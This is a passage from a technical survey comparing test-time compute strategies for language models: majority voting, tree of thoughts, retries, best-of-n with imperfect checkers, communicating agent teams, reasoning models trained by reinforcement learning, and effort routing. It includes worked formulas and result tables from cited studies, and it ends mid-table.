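The other methods answered 100 questions from each of five datasets: GSM8K, MATH, CommonsenseQA, HotpotQA and TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems. In the main comparison, each method could use up to 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question. Within that limit, self-consistency sampled 20 chains of thought, debate ran three rounds with six agents, and Reflexion made ten attempts with nine reflections between them.

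Self-consistency beat debate and Reflexion on four of the five datasets and roughly matched them on HotpotQA. Prompts that ask for a plan or simpler questions are variants of chain of thought, and a program can also take a vote over their answers. Plan-and-solve with a vote beat ordinary self-consistency on HotpotQA, but the ordinary version did as well or better in most other cases. The main results came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and three open models of the time showed a similar pattern.

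Wang and colleagues suggest that debate does worse because the agents' answers stop being independent. The answers became less varied with each round, which makes it harder for a vote to correct a shared mistake. Later rounds also use more tokens because each agent's prompt includes the others' responses.

In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) objects that 100 questions per dataset are too few to distinguish differences of less than about ten points from chance. Mirzaei repeated the comparison with confidence intervals, using 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500 and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each method was compared with a vote over as many chains as the model could generate with the same number of output tokens. No method was reliably better than the vote in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method was reliably worse. In all ten, the model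 had to judge or rewrite its own work. Only two of the ten remained significant after a stricter correction for running 36 tests.

One test isolated the effect of judging. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and Mirzaei compared the solution the model picked as best with the most common answer among the eight. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model size | Problems | Model picks | Most common answer |
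|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | GSM8K | 71.3 | 79.3 |
| 1.5 billion | MATH-500 | 46.7 | 58.0 |
| 3 billion | GSM8K | 84.0 | 89.3 |
| 3 billion | MATH-500 | 52.0 | 69.3 |
| 7 billion | GSM8K | 90.7 | 92.7 |
| 7 billion | MATH-500 | 71.3 | 72.7 |

The gap nearly closed at 7 billion parameters, mostly because the larger model's pick matched the majority answer more often. When the two differed and one was right, the majority answer was still usually the correct one.

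These are small models by current standards, and Mirzaei didn't test ToT. Both datasets also suit voting, because their answers are easy to match.

### Tree of thoughts against 100 chains

The Game of 24 was the exception in Wang and colleagues' tests. With GPT-4, ToT beat the other strategies by a wide margin, even allowing for its cost. They report that it lost to simple sampling with GPT-3.5, but their detailed results from 100 games show that this loss depends on how the program chooses an answer.

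| Method | Generator | Evaluator | Top answer correct | Any final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chains of thought | GPT-4 | none | 17 | 56 |
| ToT | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74 | 76 |
| ToT, one score per thought | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 73 | 75 |
| ToT | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 68 | 72 |
| ToT | GPT-4 | random | 0 | 4 |
| 100 chains of thought | GPT-3.5 | none | 4 | 46 |
| ToT | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 25 | 35 |
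| ToT | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 30 | 38 |

With GPT-3.5, repeated sampling beats tree of thoughts 46 to 35 if a program can check every answer, but loses 4 to 25 if it can't. Checking is trivial in this game, so the first comparison is fair here. An agent that couldn't check its answers would have done better with the tree, even using the weaker model.

A cheaper model can serve as the evaluator. Tree search solved 76% of games for $159.87 with GPT-4 scoring the thoughts, and 72% for $33.53 with GPT-3.5 scoring them. At the 47 cents per puzzle that Yao and colleagues paid, 100 chains for each of 100 puzzles would cost $47. The tree with the cheaper evaluator therefore beat 100 chains for less money, which is a strong result for search by the sceptics' own standard. With each thought scored once instead of three times, the search solved only one fewer game.

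With random scoring, only 0.8% of the search's final answers were correct, compared with 7.6% of ordinary chains of thought. This is probably because the generator lists many possible equations, good and bad, and the search depends on the evaluator to choose among them.

### Retrying until an answer passes

*Are Retrials All You Need?* (Potamitis and Arora, 2025) tests an even simpler approach than voting, in which each method retries a problem whenever its answer is wrong, without the model being told what the mistake was. A method stops when it has solved every problem or used up its budget. The paper compares direct prompts, chain of thought, ToT and Reflexion, using GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B.

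The signal to retry comes from outside the model. In the Game of 24, a program checks whether the formula equals 24, and in HumanEval, it runs the code on tests. HotpotQA has no such check, so the signal comes from the hidden reference answer, which Potamitis and Arora acknowledge as a limitation.

Within these budgets, chain of thought was the most cost-efficient method. With GPT-4o-mini, it solved 94% of the Game of 24 puzzles, and at a temperature of 1.0 it solved all of them with half the budget. Potamitis and Arora contrast this with a more complex method that cost roughly $600 with GPT-4, but much of the difference comes from the models' prices. They expect ToT and Reflexion to overtake the simpler methods on HumanEval with a larger budget.

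In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) checked generated code against the example tests included with each HumanEval problem, which a programmer would also have. Their program called GPT-4 up to five times per problem, raising the temperature a little after each failure and stopping when the code passed those tests. It solved 93.2% of the problems for $2.45, while language agent tree search (LATS) solved 88.0% for $134.50. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that simple retries could match the gains that agent researchers had credited to planning and reflection, though they allow that such methods may help on harder programming tasks.

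Repeated sampling can also help on harder tasks. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) tested it on the software bugs in SWE-bench Lite, counting a bug as fixed if any attempt passed the project's tests. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Five attempts with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 29.6% of the bugs for about $11, while one attempt with GPT-4o fixed 24.0% for $39. These figures assume that good tests already exist.

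### The mathematics of voting

Suppose that each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and that there is only one possible wrong answer. With an odd number of samples n, the majority is correct with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with the sum over all k greater than n/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n samples are correct. For five samples and p = 0.6, the terms for three, four and five correct samples are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 0.68. For p = 0.4, the total is 0.32. Taking more samples raises the first total and lowers the second.

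| Samples | Majority correct, p = 0.6 | Majority correct, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Voting therefore helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on questions it usually gets wrong. If a dataset contained equal numbers of each kind, the model's score would stay at 50% regardless of the number of votes. Wang and colleagues confirmed that drawing more samples lowered accuracy on questions where the most common answer was wrong.

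When there are several wrong answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes. An answer with a probability of 0.3 will win given enough samples if no other answer has a probability above 0.2. A vote over many samples therefore picks the correct answer if it is the model's most likely one.

### The mathematics of best of n

With a perfect checker, one correct sample is enough. All n samples fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of success is

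1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the original ToT experiments, a single chain of thought solved 4% of games on average. If every game had a 4% chance, 100 tries would solve 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or 98% of them, but they solved only 49%. So the chance of success must have varied widely between games, and many must have had almost none. Those are the games where search can help, because more samples add very little.

ToT solved 74 of the same 100 games, so at least 25 of its successes were games that 100 chains had missed. But it also used more tokens. By the corrected counts, it used 19,200 per puzzle, which is enough for about 216 chains. Yao and colleagues didn't report a test with that many chains, and we can't predict the result from their averages. Two invented sets of 100 games, both consistent with the published figures, give very different results.

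| Chance of success per chain | Average | Solved in 100 tries | Solved in 216 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 games at 8.2%, 51 games at 0% | 4% | 49 | 49 |
| 7 games at 49%, 93 games at 0.6% | 4% | 49 | 75 |

No amount of sampling would match tree of thoughts in the first set, but in the second, sampling matches it with the same number of tokens. We would need the success rate for each game to settle the question.

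In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) uses per-problem success rates for 128 problems from MATH. Llama-3-8B's average success rate was 27%. At the measured rates, ten tries per problem would solve 61% of the problems, compared with 96% if they were all equally hard. The 61% is lower because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Adding Gemma-7B as a second model would give limited help, since it tended to fail on the same problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the chance of failing any one problem falls exponentially with more tries, but the average over many problems falls much more slowly if some of them have tiny success rates.

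A model that is very unlikely to solve a problem in one try can still solve it if sampled enough times. In Brown and colleagues' tests on MATH, Llama-3-8B produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of problems with 100 samples per problem and to 98.4% with 10,000. But picking out the correct answer was much harder. Over the same range, the best result from voting or a trained scorer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

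### When the checker makes mistakes

Iyengar gives a formula for best of n with an imperfect checker. Let τ be the probability that the checker accepts a correct answer and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A sample is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and the checker accepts it, correct or not, with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the program picks at random among the accepted answers, the chance of success is

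(a / s) · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

The second factor, the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer, approaches 1 as n grows. More samples don't raise the first factor, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time, and the checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Then 18% of samples are both correct and accepted (a = 0.18), and 26% are accepted overall (s = 0.26), so success can't exceed 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%.

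| Samples | Perfect checker | Imperfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 5 | 67% | 54% |
| 20 | 99% | 69% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 69% |

If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, f is 0 and the limit is 100%, even if it rejects many correct ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) also argues that wrongly rejected answers matter less than wrongly accepted ones, because the program can keep sampling until a correct one passes. For the shopping agent, an overly strict check of delivery charges would waste some attempts, while a check that ignored those charges could approve the wrong lamp.

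### Independent attempts can't share discoveries

The main reply to the sceptics is that independent samples waste partial progress. If one attempt solves the first half of a problem and another would have solved the second half, both still fail. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference as a formula. Suppose that a task has m stages and that agent i needs time Xᵢⱼ for stage j. The time until the first success is

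- for independent agents, the minimum over i of (Xᵢ₁ + … + Xᵢₘ);
- for a team that shares each advance, the sum over j of the minimum over i of Xᵢⱼ.

Suppose one agent would need 1, 5 and 1 hours for the three stages of a task, and another would need 4, 1 and 4. Working independently, they would take 7 and 9 hours, so the first success comes after 7. If both move on to the next stage as soon as either finishes the current one, they finish in 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 hours. Tree search relies on the same advantage when it continues from the best partial solution instead of starting again.

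Park and colleagues tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid games without instructions, so agents have to discover the rules by playing. They gave identical Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents a shared folder for findings, failures and scores, with no assigned roles or central controller. The table shows the percentage of attempts that completed a game, averaged over 25 games.

| Number of agents | Independent | Communicating | Independent agents needed to match |
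|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 33 |

The teams used nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of independent agents. But to match the teams' results, independent agents would have needed 3.8 times the tokens of the three-agent team and 4.9 times those of the five-agent team, so the teams still do better with the same number of tokens. This advantage came from very few games, since the team of five completed only four of the 25. In one of those four, the team succeeded in 65% of its attempts, while all 64 single agents failed.

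Communication between agents helped only when they had enough budget to explore, and independent agents did better at low token budgets. In both games that Park and colleagues tested, a team of five agents that each had a fifth of the usual number of actions did worse than one agent with the full number.

The agents also needed a reliable way to recognize progress, which ARC-AGI-3 provides by showing when they complete a level. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, often gives no such feedback until the end. Teams of two solved 60.7% of its tasks, while at least one of two independent agents succeeded on 62.4%. That small difference could easily be chance, but the teams showed none of the large gains seen in the games.

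Tree search also needs a reliable scorer. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared several tree searches with best-of-eight sampling on 23 sets of mathematics problems. All used the same trained scorer, which rates individual reasoning steps. Best of eight averaged 72.7%, the best beam search 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. The tree searches generated considerably more tokens but had no significant advantage, because the scorer was less reliable early in a solution, where a search depends on it most.

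The team results on ARC-AGI-3 also reflect the limits of Sonnet 4.6, which completed fewer than 1% of games on its own. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 13.3% by itself and 85.1% in a harness that had a single agent build a model of each game and keep a memory. These scores use the benchmark's official measure, which also rewards using few actions. Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on the benchmark.

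## The case for models trained to reason

Voting and tree search help models that write one short line of reasoning and seldom go back to correct it. Reasoning models need less of this help because their developers train them, mainly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought in which they try an approach, check it, and start again if it fails. Advocates of these models argue that a search program outside the model therefore adds little.

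### Training with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning makes high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward outputs less likely. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) described in *DeepSeek-R1* how the Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train an open model that roughly matched o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in mathematics.

They began with a version called R1-Zero, which had no worked examples of reasoning to imitate. In each round of training, the model wrote 16 outputs for each of 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding. A program rewarded outputs that had the correct final answer and outputs that kept to the required format. It then compared the reward rᵢ for each output with the rewards for the other outputs on the same question:

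Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose all 16 outputs have the right format, four are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 point. Without the format reward, which is the same for every output, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct output gets A = 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training raises the probability of the text in the correct outputs and lowers it for the wrong ones.

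Because the accuracy reward depends only on the final answer, a chain of thought with a corrected mistake receives the same reward as one with no mistakes. If checking earlier steps leads to more correct answers, training makes checking more common, without anyone having to show the model how to backtrack. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its outputs grew steadily longer, and at one point it suddenly began to use "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step.

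R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. For the final model, R1, the researchers added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training, including some on general tasks such as writing.

### Backtracking in text and in a tree

In the Game of 24 with 4, 9, 10 and 13, a reasoning model might also begin with 4 + 9 = 13. It could try a few calculations with the remaining 10, 13 and 13, write that none of them works, and return to the original four numbers. A tree of thoughts (ToT) program would have dropped that position and left it out of the prompts for other branches. The reasoning model's failed attempt stays in its context, where it can help the model avoid similar mistakes but also takes up space and may mislead it.

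| | Tree held by a program | Backtracking within a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to go back | a rule based on scores | the model's own text |
| Failed steps | absent from other branches | still in the context |
| Size of a step | set by a designer | chosen as the model writes |
| Record of what it has tried | exact | depends on the model using its own text correctly |
| Speed | can extend branches in parallel | one token after another |

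Neither kind of backtracking can undo a purchase or supply a delivery charge that the shopping agent hasn't looked up.

DeepSeek's researchers compared R1 with GPT-4o, a model without this training, on 366 problems from 2024 mathematics contests. R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, and GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 output tokens. A vote over 16 of GPT-4o's answers used more tokens than R1 but barely improved the result. On AIME 2024, a vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with a single chain. The researchers say voting helps so little because independent samples don't build on each other, the same weakness that Park and colleagues found in independent agents.

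Some of that gap comes from comparing two different models. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model but isn't a reasoning model, scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, so reasoning training probably accounts for most of the remaining 40 points. The gain was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, of which V3 fixed 42.0% and R1 49.2%. The researchers had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took a long time to evaluate. R1 also couldn't use tools such as search engines. These results from early 2025 therefore make a strong case for reasoning models in mathematics but a weaker one for agents.

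*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) tested more directly how models choose actions, using a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. R1 came close to human performance and repeated known combinations less often than ordinary models did. However, it retried failed combinations more often than people or o1 did. A search program can keep a record of such failures.

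### DeepSeek's attempt at tree search

DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) while developing R1. The researchers prompted the model to divide its answers into marked steps and used a trained value model to guide the search. They planned to train both models on the answers the search found, then search again with the improved models, much as AlphaGo improved by playing against itself.

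This failed to scale for two reasons. A language model has vastly more possible continuations than a chess player has moves, and when the researchers capped the number of extensions at each node, the search could get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also needed a value model that could judge small steps accurately, which was hard to train. The researchers had similar trouble with a scorer for individual reasoning steps, because a step in general reasoning is hard even to define. ToT avoids this problem only because a person defines the steps for each task.

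The failure was in using search to train a model. The researchers say that MCTS can still improve answers after training if a good value model is available, and that their experience doesn't rule out the approach.

### Prompts that no longer help

Few-shot prompting, which had helped GPT-3 so much, consistently lowered R1's performance. DeepSeek's researchers therefore recommend describing the problem directly and specifying the output format, without solved examples. An agent's prompt would still have to list the permitted actions, but would not need to show them in use.

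Asking for a chain of thought has also lost much of its value. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) compared "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly. They gave eight models 198 graduate-level science questions, asking each question 25 times with each prompt. For models without reasoning training, the gains from the step-by-step prompt ranged from 4.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, which could be chance, to 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

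| Reasoning model | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|
| o3-mini | +2.9 points |
| o4-mini | +3.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.3 points |

The reasoning models took 20% to 80% longer with an added instruction to reason. Gemini 2.5 Flash also became less consistent, and the share of questions it answered correctly all 25 times fell by 13.1 percentage points. Multiple-choice questions are a limited guide to how agents perform, because agents also need to gather information. But these results suggest that the instruction adds little once a model has learned to reason by default.

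### Reasoning effort as a cost control

A designer controls how much computation a tree search uses by setting the number of branches, levels and scores. Many reasoning models instead offer an effort setting, such as low, medium or high, which changes how much they write before they answer. An agent can use a different setting at each step, since opening a known page takes less thought than deciding how to recover from a mistake.

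In *ARES*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small router model, Qwen3-1.7B, to choose the reasoning effort for each step. For training data, they took short, successful runs and tested each step three times at each effort setting. They normally labeled a step with the lowest setting that produced the right action all three times. The router learned to write a brief reason before the label. Switching effort within one model lets the agent keep its cached prompt, which it would lose by switching to another model.

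In a further stage of reinforcement learning, the router received 5 points if the agent completed the task, minus the average penalty per step for the effort levels it chose. The penalty was 0.2 points for low effort, 0.5 for medium and 1.0 for high. A successful ten-step run with one step at high effort and nine at low would earn 5 − 0.28 = 4.72 points, compared with 4.0 for ten steps at high effort. Failed runs had no effort penalty, because otherwise the router could have learned to choose low effort on hard tasks and fail, just to reduce the penalty.

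The agent ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small open reasoning model. The tests covered customer service for a shop and an airline, research questions (BrowseComp-Plus) and tasks on websites (WebArena). The table gives success rates in percent, with the number of reasoning tokens per task, in thousands, in brackets.

| Effort | Shop | Airline | Research | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always low | 35.0 (0.2) | 32.0 (0.3) | 8.0 (0.3) | 37.4 (0.5) |
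| Always medium | 47.3 (1.2) | 42.0 (2.0) | 34.0 (3.6) | 42.6 (4.2) |
| Always high | 54.8 (8.8) | 38.0 (17.5) | 42.7 (12.3) | 45.0 (21.4) |
| Router | 54.8 (5.7) | 36.0 (13.6) | 41.3 (6.8) | 46.5 (11.7) |
| Router with reinforcement learning | 58.5 (4.1) | 42.0 (2.7) | – | – |

Before reinforcement learning, the router used 22% to 45% fewer tokens than constant high effort, with success rates within two points of it. Reinforcement learning increased the saving to 53% for the shop and 85% for the airline. But for the airline, using medium effort throughout worked equally well and used fewer tokens. On the websites, the router chose high effort most often when the agent went back to an earlier page or changed its plan, which is when a tree search would move to another branch.

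A router trained with one model can also work with a larger one. When Yang and colleagues used the same router with gpt-oss-120b, the model completed 65.2% of the shop tasks, compared with 67.8% at constant high effort, and used 23% fewer tokens.

### Pricing a long thought

The lowest effort that produces the right action may not be the cheapest choice for the whole task. Longer reasoning can prevent a mistake that would take several steps to repair, but it can also use up tokens that the agent will need later. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PORA*, measure both effects. During training, their program copies the agent's situation and finishes the task twice, once with a short reasoning allowance at the current step and once with a long one. Both runs then follow the same rules for choosing later allowances. A small controller learns to predict the differences in final quality and total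 processing, and scores the long allowance by

U = Q + λG − p₁O − p₂H

Q is the predicted gain in quality, and G is the predicted saving in total processing, with a weight λ of 0.05. O measures how much of the remaining budget the longer allowance would take, and H measures how far it would leave the agent short of the minimum for later steps. The controller learns the weights p₁ and p₂ and chooses the long allowance if U is at least 0.

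In two of the test environments, the agent had 8,192 reasoning tokens for up to 20 rounds and could use up to either 128 or 1,024 tokens in each. If it used every allowance in full, it could use long reasoning in only six of the 20 rounds. Suppose 2,000 tokens and ten rounds remain. By the paper's formulas, O is then 0.40 and H is 0.02. With the weights on both at their starting value of 0.05, the penalty is about 0.02. Assuming no change in total processing, the controller would therefore choose long reasoning if it expected this to raise the success rate by three percentage points, but not if it expected a gain of only one point.

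Yan and colleagues compared this with fixed allowances in the same agent and with search methods, including language agent tree search (LATS). Every method below uses Google's Gemma 4 31B, and the figures are success rates in percent. In the memory tests, an agent must answer questions from stored information, which it keeps in a different form in each test.

| Test | Tasks | Always short | Always long | PORA | LATS |
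|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, labelled entries | 155 | 74.2 | 73.5 | 77.4 | 44.5 |
| Memory, search by meaning | 155 | 71.0 | 74.8 | 81.3 | 49.7 |
| Memory, running summary | 155 | 79.4 | 83.9 | 81.3 | 60.0 |
| Programming | 126 | 68.3 | 73.0 | 73.8 | 38.9 |
| Retail service | 40 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 65.0 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 91.8 | 95.0 | 95.4 | 95.6 |

An agent that always used short reasoning beat LATS on every test except MATH500. This result supports the view that search adds little to a capable reasoning model, although the agents also differed in other ways, such as how they planned and repaired their work. Forest-of-Thought, which searches several trees, matched PORA's 72.5% on the retail tasks but used 98.4 million tokens to PORA's 3.3 million.

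The benefit of varying the allowance is less certain. In programming, PORA solved one more problem than constant long reasoning and used about half the tokens. On MATH500, it solved two more problems and made 31% fewer model requests. But constant long reasoning did better when memory was held as a running summary. The controllers for the memory tests learned from at most 24 pairs of runs. In one of those tests, halving the learned prices reduced PORA's success rate from 81.3% to 72.9%, below the 74.8% for constant long reasoning. Yan and colleagues also report smaller differences between the policies with other models.

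### Can more reasoning make an agent worse?

Researchers use "overthinking" for both reasoning that wastes tokens and reasoning that leads to worse decisions. The evidence for waste is much better. In Yang and colleagues' tests on websites, high reasoning effort used five times as many tokens as medium effort and raised the success rate from 42.6% to 45.0%.

They also argue that too much reasoning lowers success, since high effort did worse than medium on the airline tasks. But the four-point gap is only two tasks out of 50, and the router's lead over constant high effort on the websites is also about two tasks, out of roughly 129. Yang and colleagues did see agents lose focus or write actions in the wrong format after long reasoning, so the harm may be real, but these differences are too small to establish it. Too little reasoning was a far greater problem in the research tasks, where success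 fell from 42.7% to 8.0% at low effort.

### Losing track of the state

A long chain of thought can fail because the model loses track of an exact position, even when it understands the task. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested this with puzzles in which a model must rearrange a list by swapping neighbouring items. A puzzle's depth is the fewest swaps that solve it. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and fewer than 10% beyond depth 50.

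Their explanation is that errors become more likely as a chain grows. If the chance of an error starts at ε₀ and rises by c with each step, the chance of completing m steps without an error is at most

exp(−ε₀m − c · m(m + 1)/2)

For GPT-4o, they estimated ε₀ = 0.02 and c = 0.001, which gives a limit of 77% for 10 steps, 50% for 22 and 34% for 30. The close match with the measured results is expected, because they fitted the formula to the same data. They call the depth at which accuracy falls to 50% the deterministic horizon. It was 22 for GPT-4o, 29 for R1 and 31 for o3-mini, so reasoning training seems to extend the horizon without removing it.

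Giving the models a program that solves such puzzles exactly made a much larger difference. On puzzles deeper than 20 swaps, twelve models scored 17% to 42% by reasoning alone and 76% to 94% with the solver. Encouraging longer reasoning added about one point, as did fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 ideal solutions. Guo and colleagues take the fine-tuning result as a sign that the limit comes from the models' architecture.

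The comparison favours the tool because the solver does the difficult part of the task without error, so Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is an upper limit on the benefit of tools. They also ran the reasoning models at medium effort, and higher settings might extend the horizon. Their solver uses breadth-first search over exact positions, whereas a tree of thoughts relies on a language model to generate and score the positions. The results therefore support letting a reasoning model call conventional programs for exact bookkeeping more than they support building a search around the model.

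### Spending more than training used

Structure outside the model may become useful again for problems that need more reasoning than the model practised in training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) uses the term "compute extrapolation" for a model's ability to keep improving when it uses more computation per task than it did in training. For example, a model trained with chains of up to 100,000 tokens has this ability if it keeps improving at a million tokens. Tillman thinks that o1 and R1 lacked it, and that AI companies have begun to master it only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields.

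Tillman sets the threshold N so that tasks using no more than N account for 99% of training compute, which keeps a few unusually long tasks from distorting the measure. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which extra computation stops helping. The slope is the gain beyond N divided by the gain the earlier trend predicts. If the trend predicts a rise from 60% to 80% but the model reaches only 70%, the slope is 0.5.

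The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found evidence of such a change in cybersecurity tests. Earlier models soon stopped improving with more tokens because they lost track of their situation, failed to recover from mistakes or planned poorly. Since November 2025, leading models have benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger. AISI also found, in data on 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, that tasks which take people longer tend to need more tokens, so each increase in budget lets models complete more of them.

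MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports diminishing returns and an eventual plateau for models from every release period it examined. It estimates that matching the effect of ten times more training compute takes about 25 times more compute per task. The two findings are compatible if newer models also plateau, but at much larger budgets.

When longer chains stop helping, any remaining budget has to go into something else, such as more samples, a search or a team of agents. Voting raised even R1's AIME score from 79.8% to 86.7%. Tillman expects further progress from managing the model's context better and from using larger groups of agents, and notes that training can teach models to work in such groups. Coordination would then be partly a learned skill and depend less on hand-designed search procedures.

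## Whether a model can judge an unfinished plan

A search run outside the model uses much of its computation for scoring. In the estimate for tree of thoughts on the Game of 24, the evaluator accounted for about 96% of the calls. Those calls are useful only if the scores usually favour branches that lead to a solution, and the evaluator must score each branch before its outcome is known.

### How mistakes add up over the levels

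Suppose only one branch at each level can lead to a solution, and the evaluator keeps it with probability q. The path to the solution then survives d levels with probability qᵈ. If q is 0.9, the path has a 73% chance of surviving three levels, the depth of the Game of 24, and a 35% chance of surviving ten. For a 90% chance of surviving ten levels, q would have to be about 0.99.

Keeping several branches raises q, because the right one no longer has to rank first. Suppose every state has eight candidates, and the evaluator ranks any given wrong candidate above the right one 10% of the time. If the program keeps only the top candidate, it keeps the right one at each level with probability 0.9⁷, or 48%. If it keeps the top five, it almost always keeps the right one at the first level. At each later level, the five states produce 40 candidates, 39 of them wrong, and the program keeps the right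 one 65% of the time.

| States kept | After 1 level | After 3 levels | After 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 11% | 0.06% |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 42% | 2% |

Real tasks are often easier than this, because several branches may work. But the calculation also assumes the evaluator's mistakes are independent. If they were, taking the majority of three verdicts would cut the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, and a search that kept one state would still have a workable one after three levels 55% of the time. In practice, a model may repeat the same mistake each time. When Wang and colleagues used one score per thought instead of three in the Game of 24, the search solved only one fewer game.

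Extra branches may not be independent either. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that differently worded branches often follow the same reasoning, but Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) counts visits to each one separately, so it can use its compute budget exploring one idea several times. The paper replaces exact visit counts with a learned estimate of how familiar a line of reasoning is. This improved on standard MCTS in mathematics and search tasks.

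Another remedy is to keep earlier partial solutions available in case the evaluator has overrated the new ones. The method in *Beyond the Frontier* stores them in a pool, divides the pool at random into groups, and picks the best from each. An overrated partial solution can then displace only others in its own group. On mathematics benchmarks, this method was more accurate than strong search methods that used the same kind of evaluator and the same number of tokens.

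### How accurate the evaluator has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how good an evaluator must be before search beats simpler methods. Their tasks were 400 questions from Spider and 300 from Bird, which call for a database query in the language SQL, and 500 grade-school math problems from GSM8K, which the model solved by writing a short Python program. CodeLlama-13B, a small open model, generated the programs for all three methods:

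- Re-ranking is best of n. The generator writes five complete programs, and the evaluator picks one.
- Iterative correction takes the best program and has the generator revise it for up to ten rounds. It stops early if the score passes 0.99 or fails to improve for three rounds.
- Tree search builds a program one SQL clause or one line of Python at a time. The generator completes the program several times from each new line, and the line gets the score of its best completion.

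The tree search scored completed programs because language models had struggled to score partial ones in a preliminary test. Its evaluation task was therefore easier than the one in tree of thoughts, which involves scoring partial solutions.

Chen and colleagues varied the evaluator's accuracy by simulating one with access to the right answers. It returned the true score s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise. Re-ranking improved steadily as τ rose. Tree search did worse than re-ranking and iterative correction when τ was 0.8 or less, then improved sharply and overtook both at 0.9. Iterative correction was usually no better than re-ranking until τ reached 1.

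The rule that search needs an evaluator with at least 90% accuracy is approximate. The threshold in the experiment was somewhere between 80% and 90%. The simulated mistakes were also random, whereas a real evaluator may misjudge every program with the same flaw.

The real evaluators of the time mostly fell short. Chen and colleagues asked each model whether a program was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as its score. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which a correct program scored higher than a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. All three models are now obsolete.

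| Evaluator | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2 | 49.4 | 62.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 64.3 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.5 | 76.2 | 93.8 |
| CodeLlama-13B, shown the program's output | 83.6 | 79.6 | 70.6 |
| GPT-3.5, shown the program's output | 90.0 | 89.2 | 76.5 |

On the database tasks, running the programs helped more than switching to a better model. In half of 50 sampled pairs that CodeLlama-13B ranked wrongly, the query it preferred would not run. The improved evaluators gave such programs a score of 0 and received the output of programs that did run.

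The next table shows the percentage of problems each method answered correctly. Chen and colleagues ran tree search on only 100 of the GSM8K problems because it was very slow.

| Evaluator | Method | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | one greedy answer | 62.3 | 16.0 | 39.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | re-ranking | 58.3 | 18.0 | 47.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | iterative correction | 52.7 | 17.3 | 37.0 |
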